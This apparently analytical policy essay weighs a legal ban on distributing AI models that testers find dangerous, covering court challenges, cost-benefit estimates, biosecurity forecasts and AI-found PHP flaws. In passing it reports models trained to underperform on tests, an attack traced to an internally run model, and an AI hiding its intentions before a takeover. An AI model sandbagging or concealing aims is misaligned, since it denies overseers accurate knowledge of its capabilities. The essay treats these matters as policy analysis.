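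The Constitution normally requires a hearing before the government takes away property or a licence. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia couldn't suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be at fault. In an emergency the hearing can come afterwards, as when Chicago seized food that its inspectors considered rotten. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a ban before a hearing if a model poses an imminent danger. The argument for acting first is strongest in the days before a developer publishes the model's weights, and much weaker six months after publication, when a short delay for a hearing would change very little.

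The government may want to keep some of its evidence secret, such as a working exploit or a report from an intelligence agency. In 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled on a presidential order that made Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, sell wind farm projects near a US Navy site. The court said Ralls should have been allowed to see and rebut the unclassified evidence, but had no right to see the classified evidence. By that standard, the government's letter about Fable 5 looks open to challenge if, as Anthropic complained, it gave no details. Under the ban, a judge could let the developer's experts see dangerous test results in confidence and keep those results out of the public record.

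A developer could also claim that officials singled it out. Mark and Scher think an ordinary claim of unequal treatment is very unlikely to succeed if the regulator documents its reasons. A claim of retaliation for a company's speech is more serious. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and McSherry (2026) argue in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* that the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic were unconstitutional. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found unlawful retaliation in that dispute in August, but an appeals court upheld a parallel measure against the company in September. Choosing models for testing by published criteria would make both kinds of claim harder to bring.

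### Limits on what an agency can do

A ban created by executive order would be vulnerable in court. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts have required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher are certain that controlling AI releases is such a question. They doubt that the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used for its AI order, gives clear enough permission, because its purpose is to secure supplies, not restrict them. Since 2024 judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a court would decide for itself what "dangerous capability" means.

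Even with permission from Congress, ordinary rulemaking is slow. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for a White House review of the draft, usually 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 days for a review of the final rule:

*90 + 60 + 90 = 240 days*

That is about eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. It is longer than the four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones at hacking. If the agency wants to collect the same information from ten or more companies, the preparatory steps can add 208 days, followed by a 60-day review.

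Public comment requirements would delay the ban less than an approval regime, because an order against one model isn't a general rule and needs no comment period. But changes to the tests or thresholds would often be rules, and so would need one. An agency can skip the comment period for good cause, as federal agencies did when they tightened pilot licensing after the attacks of September 2001, but courts read that exception narrowly. It would be safer for Congress to write a shorter procedure into the statute.

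### Drafting for the courts

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime either way. This is good advice for the ban too, because the same protections would help with most of the other challenges.

Congress should define each trigger for the ban as something a model can do in a described test, and state that a model's opinions are never a trigger. If an agency can halt distribution for a short time, the government should have to file in court within 14 days and prove the danger there. The halt should end if the judge hasn't ruled by a fixed date. The law should allow the narrowest order that works and let researchers exchange copies for study. The rules on weights and on API access should be legally separable, so a court could strike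 down one and leave the other in force.

Rules that force companies to publish information also carry a legal risk, though a smaller one. Lawfare reported that the judge in xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data, left the law in force but warned that the company might eventually win. Requiring developers to give testers information in confidence would probably be easier to defend than making them publish it.

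No court has decided whether model weights are speech, whether a model's answers are, or whether closing an API to protect the public is a prior restraint. The Supreme Court has never ruled on when software counts as speech, but the gun-file case gives it a chance to. The Third Circuit refused to rehear that case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court in August, asking whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", or only with further signs that it is expressive. If the justices take the case, their answer could determine how much a developer has to prove before a judge treats its weights as speech.

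## What the ban would prevent and what it would cost

A ban that survives in court is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes. For a single model, the ban pays if

*p × H × (1 − s) > B*

Here p is the yearly chance that the model's availability leads to a catastrophe, H is the harm the catastrophe would do, and B is the benefit people would lose each year without the model. The last term, s, is the share of the risk that would remain after the ban, because criminals could use a similar model or a copy they had saved.

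Take invented figures of 0.1% for p, $1 trillion for H and $0.5 billion for B. If 30% of the risk would persist, the ban prevents more than it costs:

*0.001 × $1 trillion × (1 − 0.3) = $0.7 billion*

If 60% would persist, it doesn't:

*0.001 × $1 trillion × (1 − 0.6) = $0.4 billion*

Officials might stop distribution of a model's weights before publication in one case and after thousands of downloads in another. The model is equally dangerous and equally useful in both cases, and the only difference between them might be a month's delay.

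The ban's benefits and harms both depend on what legal substitutes are available. If a rival model is just as good at everything, banning the dangerous one takes almost nothing away from ordinary users or criminals. The ban does the most good when the substitutes are fine for ordinary work but poor at the dangerous task.

Mistaken findings can also make the ban cost more than the harm it prevents. In the earlier example of 100 models, a single tester flagged four dangerous models and about five safe ones. Banning all nine would cost $4.5 billion a year and prevent only $2.8 billion of harm, even with s at 0.3. If a second tester had to agree, nearly all the banned models would be dangerous, and the ban would again prevent more harm than it cost.

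The formula leaves out the cost of testing and enforcement, which belongs on the same side as B. Under the formula, a 0.1% chance of losing $1 trillion is also no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion, though many people would pay more than $1 billion to avoid the risk.

### Estimates for biology

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 biologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records. The respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after they learned the result of the trial with 153 novices, in which only 5% of the AI group completed the main tasks, compared with the 27% they had expected.

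The forecasters also imagined a later trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, and their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If p is that increase of 0.4 percentage points and the harm is $1 trillion, the expected loss is $4 billion a year.

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, estimated that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, equivalent to a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That is at least 25 times the loss implied by the survey. The gap comes mostly from H, because Greenblatt has in mind a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people, while the survey counted any outbreak above its minimum. Both estimates assume that such models are generally available, so neither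 gives p for a single model.

Another survey helps with s. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With closed weights, protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders, it fell back to 0.4%. About a tenth of the added risk would therefore persist:

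*(0.4 − 0.3) ÷ (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 0.11*

That is too optimistic for the ban, because the experts were judging measures that covered every leading model, and because screening DNA orders would work even against someone who had already downloaded a model.

Cheaper measures can also make a ban unnecessary. Greenblatt guesses that filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk from an open model by half or two-thirds. If filtering halved p in the invented example, the harm prevented by the ban would fall from $0.7 billion to $0.35 billion, which is less than the ban would cost.

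### What people would lose

The best-known defence of open models is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies signed it. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the release of Kimi K3 and the prospect of US action against Chinese models had prompted the campaign.

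The signers argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task. Companies then compete to host and adapt the models, which lowers prices. Customers who control their own copy can't be locked into one supplier. Defenders also need models about as capable as the ones attackers use.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) adds privacy and research to the benefits of open models. A company that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to the developer, whereas with a closed model it has to rely on the provider's promise to keep the data private. Outsiders can examine an open model for hidden faults before anyone relies on it. They can also adapt it to a trade or a community, and by August 2025 developers had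 shared more than 160,000 versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

These are good arguments for open models in general, but the ban would remove only the ones that testers find dangerous. The loss from banning one model is its advantage over the best model that remains legal. A clinic that uses an open model to summarise patients' records could probably switch to a slightly weaker one and still keep the records private. A software company that needs the best available programming model would lose more. The loss would also grow if the limit stayed fixed while closed models improved behind their safeguards, because open models would do less and less to hold down the price of closed ones.

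Nobody has measured B well. Research by Nagle and Yue suggests that customers could save about 70% by switching to open models, according to MIT Sloan. But the data came from one website that handles roughly 1% of the world's spending on running AI models, and the figure covers all open models, most of which the ban would not affect.

Some researchers think the main benefit of open models is that they help make AI safer. Greenblatt thinks releasing the models in his estimate would probably do more good than harm despite the deaths, because outside researchers could use them to study how to keep AI under control. This conclusion depends on his estimate of a roughly 30% chance of an AI takeover. He still declines to campaign for such releases, which he calls "a large tax in blood". He would oppose open weights once models could speed up AI research by about half or copy themselves and survive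 without human help. He notes that the benefit would shrink if companies gave outside researchers better access, so a ban that let researchers keep and exchange the weights would preserve much of it.

Both sides have money at stake. Many of the letter's signers sell chips, hosting or products that depend on open models. Companies with closed models gain when governments scrutinise open ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) reported that Trump adviser David Sacks and others complained this could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules protect the largest companies from competition. OpenAI signed the letter within days of that article.

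### How far the supporters disagree with the ban

The letter's signers oppose prohibiting open weights but accept that such weights carry "real and distinct risks". They ask for testing and for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". The ban is close to what they want if "demonstrated harms" includes dangerous abilities that testers have demonstrated, but it acts too early for them if the phrase means only harm that has already happened.

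The AI Frontiers essay comes closer still. It argues that powerful open models should be legal by default and restricted only when they pose an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. It would accept requiring developers to get third-party tests before release and share the results with government institutes. The developer would then decide whether to release the model and document that decision, whereas the ban would prohibit release after a confirmed finding of danger. The essay's claim that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages was easier to defend in August 2025 than after the hacking results of 2026.

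Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities are a public good". He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models as a category. He proposed compulsory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but did not say what should happen to a model that fails. The tests would only inform the public if failure had no consequences, but his proposal would be an approval regime if failure blocked release.

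As models improve, the condition in Amodei's sentence will exclude more of them. In August the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched the restricted Mythos 5 at attacking networks.

Amodei also disputes that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a biological weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

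### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders who have only closed models can be left without help in analysing an attack. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, the company had more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking AI agents to analyse. Closed models refused to help because the logs were full of real attack commands, so the staff used the open model GLM-5.2. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they finished in hours what would normally take days, without sending any stolen passwords outside the company's computers. The company added that this was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. Under the ban, Hugging Face could have kept a copy of GLM-5.2 it already had, but a company attacked the following week might have had no legal way to get one.

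The flaws found in PHP in October show how the same ability can both help and frighten defenders. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, and two flaws let an attacker without a password take over many PHP servers. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer had noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024. Work on it stalled because nobody knew how to exploit it, and the volunteers and staff responsible for security couldn't agree on a fix.

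On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's security company Wiz also found the flaws, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. The repair then became the foundation's top priority. A ban on hacking ability would target the skill of writing such an attack, but in this case the attack persuaded the defenders to act.

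Details leaked on 20 October, a day before the fix came out, and British and EU agencies advised organisations to take systems offline. The feared wave of break-ins did not follow. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credits the secrecy that let the largest hosting companies install the fix first, and notes that the flaws were hard to exploit. But Amazon saw some attacks before the announcement, by people who had stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that the PHP project fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of them left by an incomplete earlier fix.

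Defenders did worse with a WordPress flaw that a researcher at Searchlight Cyber found using GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra that summer. The firm held back the details to give website owners a weekend to update. Others worked out from the published patch how to exploit the flaw, and criminals began doing so.

In both cases defenders found the flaw with AI and had a head start, which supports the industry letter. How much the head start helped depended on how quickly people installed the fix. The PHP case also weakens the idea that vetted access would be enough for defenders. The foundation had scanned PHP with Anthropic's restricted Mythos model earlier in the year, but the reports that revealed the full danger came later, from teams using generally available models. Calif thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model. Many people have that kind of knowledge, and few of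 them would be on a provider's list.

A ban triggered by a model's hacking ability would lose more benefit than one triggered by its help with biological weapons. A model that finds software flaws gives programmers the chance to repair them, but nobody can quickly make people immune to a new virus.

### How developers might respond

Developers would change their behaviour to avoid a finding, and some of the changes would make the public less safe.

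| Response | Counter-measure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse outside testers | Give testers a legal right of access, with fines for refusal | The developer can cooperate slowly or hand over a poor version |
| Train the model to score low | Have testers retrain it on the dangerous task before they score it | Testers who have only an API may not be able to |
| Release the weights before tests finish | Require a short period behind an API first | Harmless models wait too, and a second tester may need longer |
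| Move abroad | Apply the ban to anyone who serves customers in the country | Foreign sites can still offer free downloads |
| Keep the strongest models for internal use | Require outside tests and incident reports for those models | Only testers with access to the company can check |

Fines may not stop a developer from refusing testers, since a ban on its main product could cost it far more. A stronger rule would presume that a model is dangerous if its developer keeps testers out. The developer would then have to prove the model safe, as every developer must under an approval regime.

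Training a model to score low is harder to deal with, because an honest developer that removes dangerous knowledge also lowers the score. Testers can tell the two apart by measuring how much retraining it takes to restore the ability. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, fine-tuning undid ordinary safeguards far sooner than it restored knowledge missing from the training data. If the ability returns almost at once, it was probably hidden rather than removed. The law could make hiding an ability an offence, though proving intent would probably require internal documents or a whistle-blower.

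The industry letter warns that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. A company that sells API access would gain little by moving, because the ban would still apply to its sales at home. The warning is more credible for developers of open models, who give their weights away and so have fewer sales to lose.

Developers may be most tempted to respond to the ban by using their best models internally and selling weaker ones. Outsiders would then know less about what the most capable systems can do. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) traces the July attack to a model running inside OpenAI. A ban on distribution would not have covered that model. Some of the risk the ban removed from the market could therefore return inside the companies, which is another reason to expect s to be above zero even for a closed model.

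### Waiting for a first disaster

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander argues against campaigning for a ban now. He doubts that open weights will last, and he thinks governments will act on their own after a first, limited disaster. He argues that people resent the burden of preventing a threat but demand drastic action once it has hurt somebody. He concludes that safety advocates should use their influence only on dangers for which the first warning would come too late.

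He thinks hacking would give enough warning. Criminals might use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, but the government would step in long before the internet collapsed. He expects the same of biological terrorism, because most people who attempt it are incompetent. The median non-state attack he looked at killed no one. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and an anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one would be enough for the government to "ban everything". Meanwhile, the public would keep the benefits of open models, and supporters of those models would have a chance to show that defenders can win.

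Alexander makes an exception for an AI that tries to take over, because a clever one would hide its intentions until it was ready. He estimates that open models are about six months behind closed ones, so he expects most of the danger to appear in closed models first.

His own strongest counterargument is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. Suppose that people attempt such attacks at random, once every two years on average, and that AI takes one year to get from the first level to the second. The chance of a year without any warning is then about 61%:

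*e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61*

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier. With three attempts a year, the chance of no warning would fall to about 5%. He adds that hacking alone should get the public's attention. The argument therefore depends on how often people try and how fast models improve, and nobody knows either rate.

AI can improve faster than forecasters expect. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. An attack would also serve as a warning only if investigators learned that AI had helped, and nobody monitors what people ask a model they have downloaded.

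What governments have done since June 2026 gives Alexander's political prediction mixed support. The US government forced Fable 5 offline without waiting for a disaster. But by early December, more than four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, Congress had passed none of the bills on dangerous models.

### Acting before the weights are public

The main reason to act earlier is that a government can't undo the release of weights. If a ban on an open model begins only after a first disaster, s is already high. Alexander could answer that the model behind the first small disaster is weak by his own account, and that the ban would come in time for the stronger ones after it. This is a good answer if each model stays about as capable as it was at release, but a model that doubles the danger this year may become more dangerous later, as people find ways to make it more capable.

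Officials can also lift a mistaken block, but they can't undo a mistaken release of a model's weights. In the invented example, wrongly blocking a model for six months costs the public $0.25 billion, after which the public gets the model. This difference favours acting early when a catastrophe would be very large, but it doesn't justify blocking every model that somebody can imagine misusing, because the small losses add up.

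Supporters of open models have their own reason to prefer an early, narrow rule. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that "one misuse could end openness altogether", and Alexander makes a similar prediction. A legislature that writes its law after an attack is unlikely to spend long on thresholds, second testers or exceptions for researchers.

A ban based on test results could take effect before the first attack. Alexander's political objection would still apply, since the companies behind the July letter would probably fight the bill even if it never removed a model. His argument for waiting is reasonable for hacking, where early attacks are frequent and people can repair the flaws, but much weaker for biology, where attempts are rare and a single one could kill millions.
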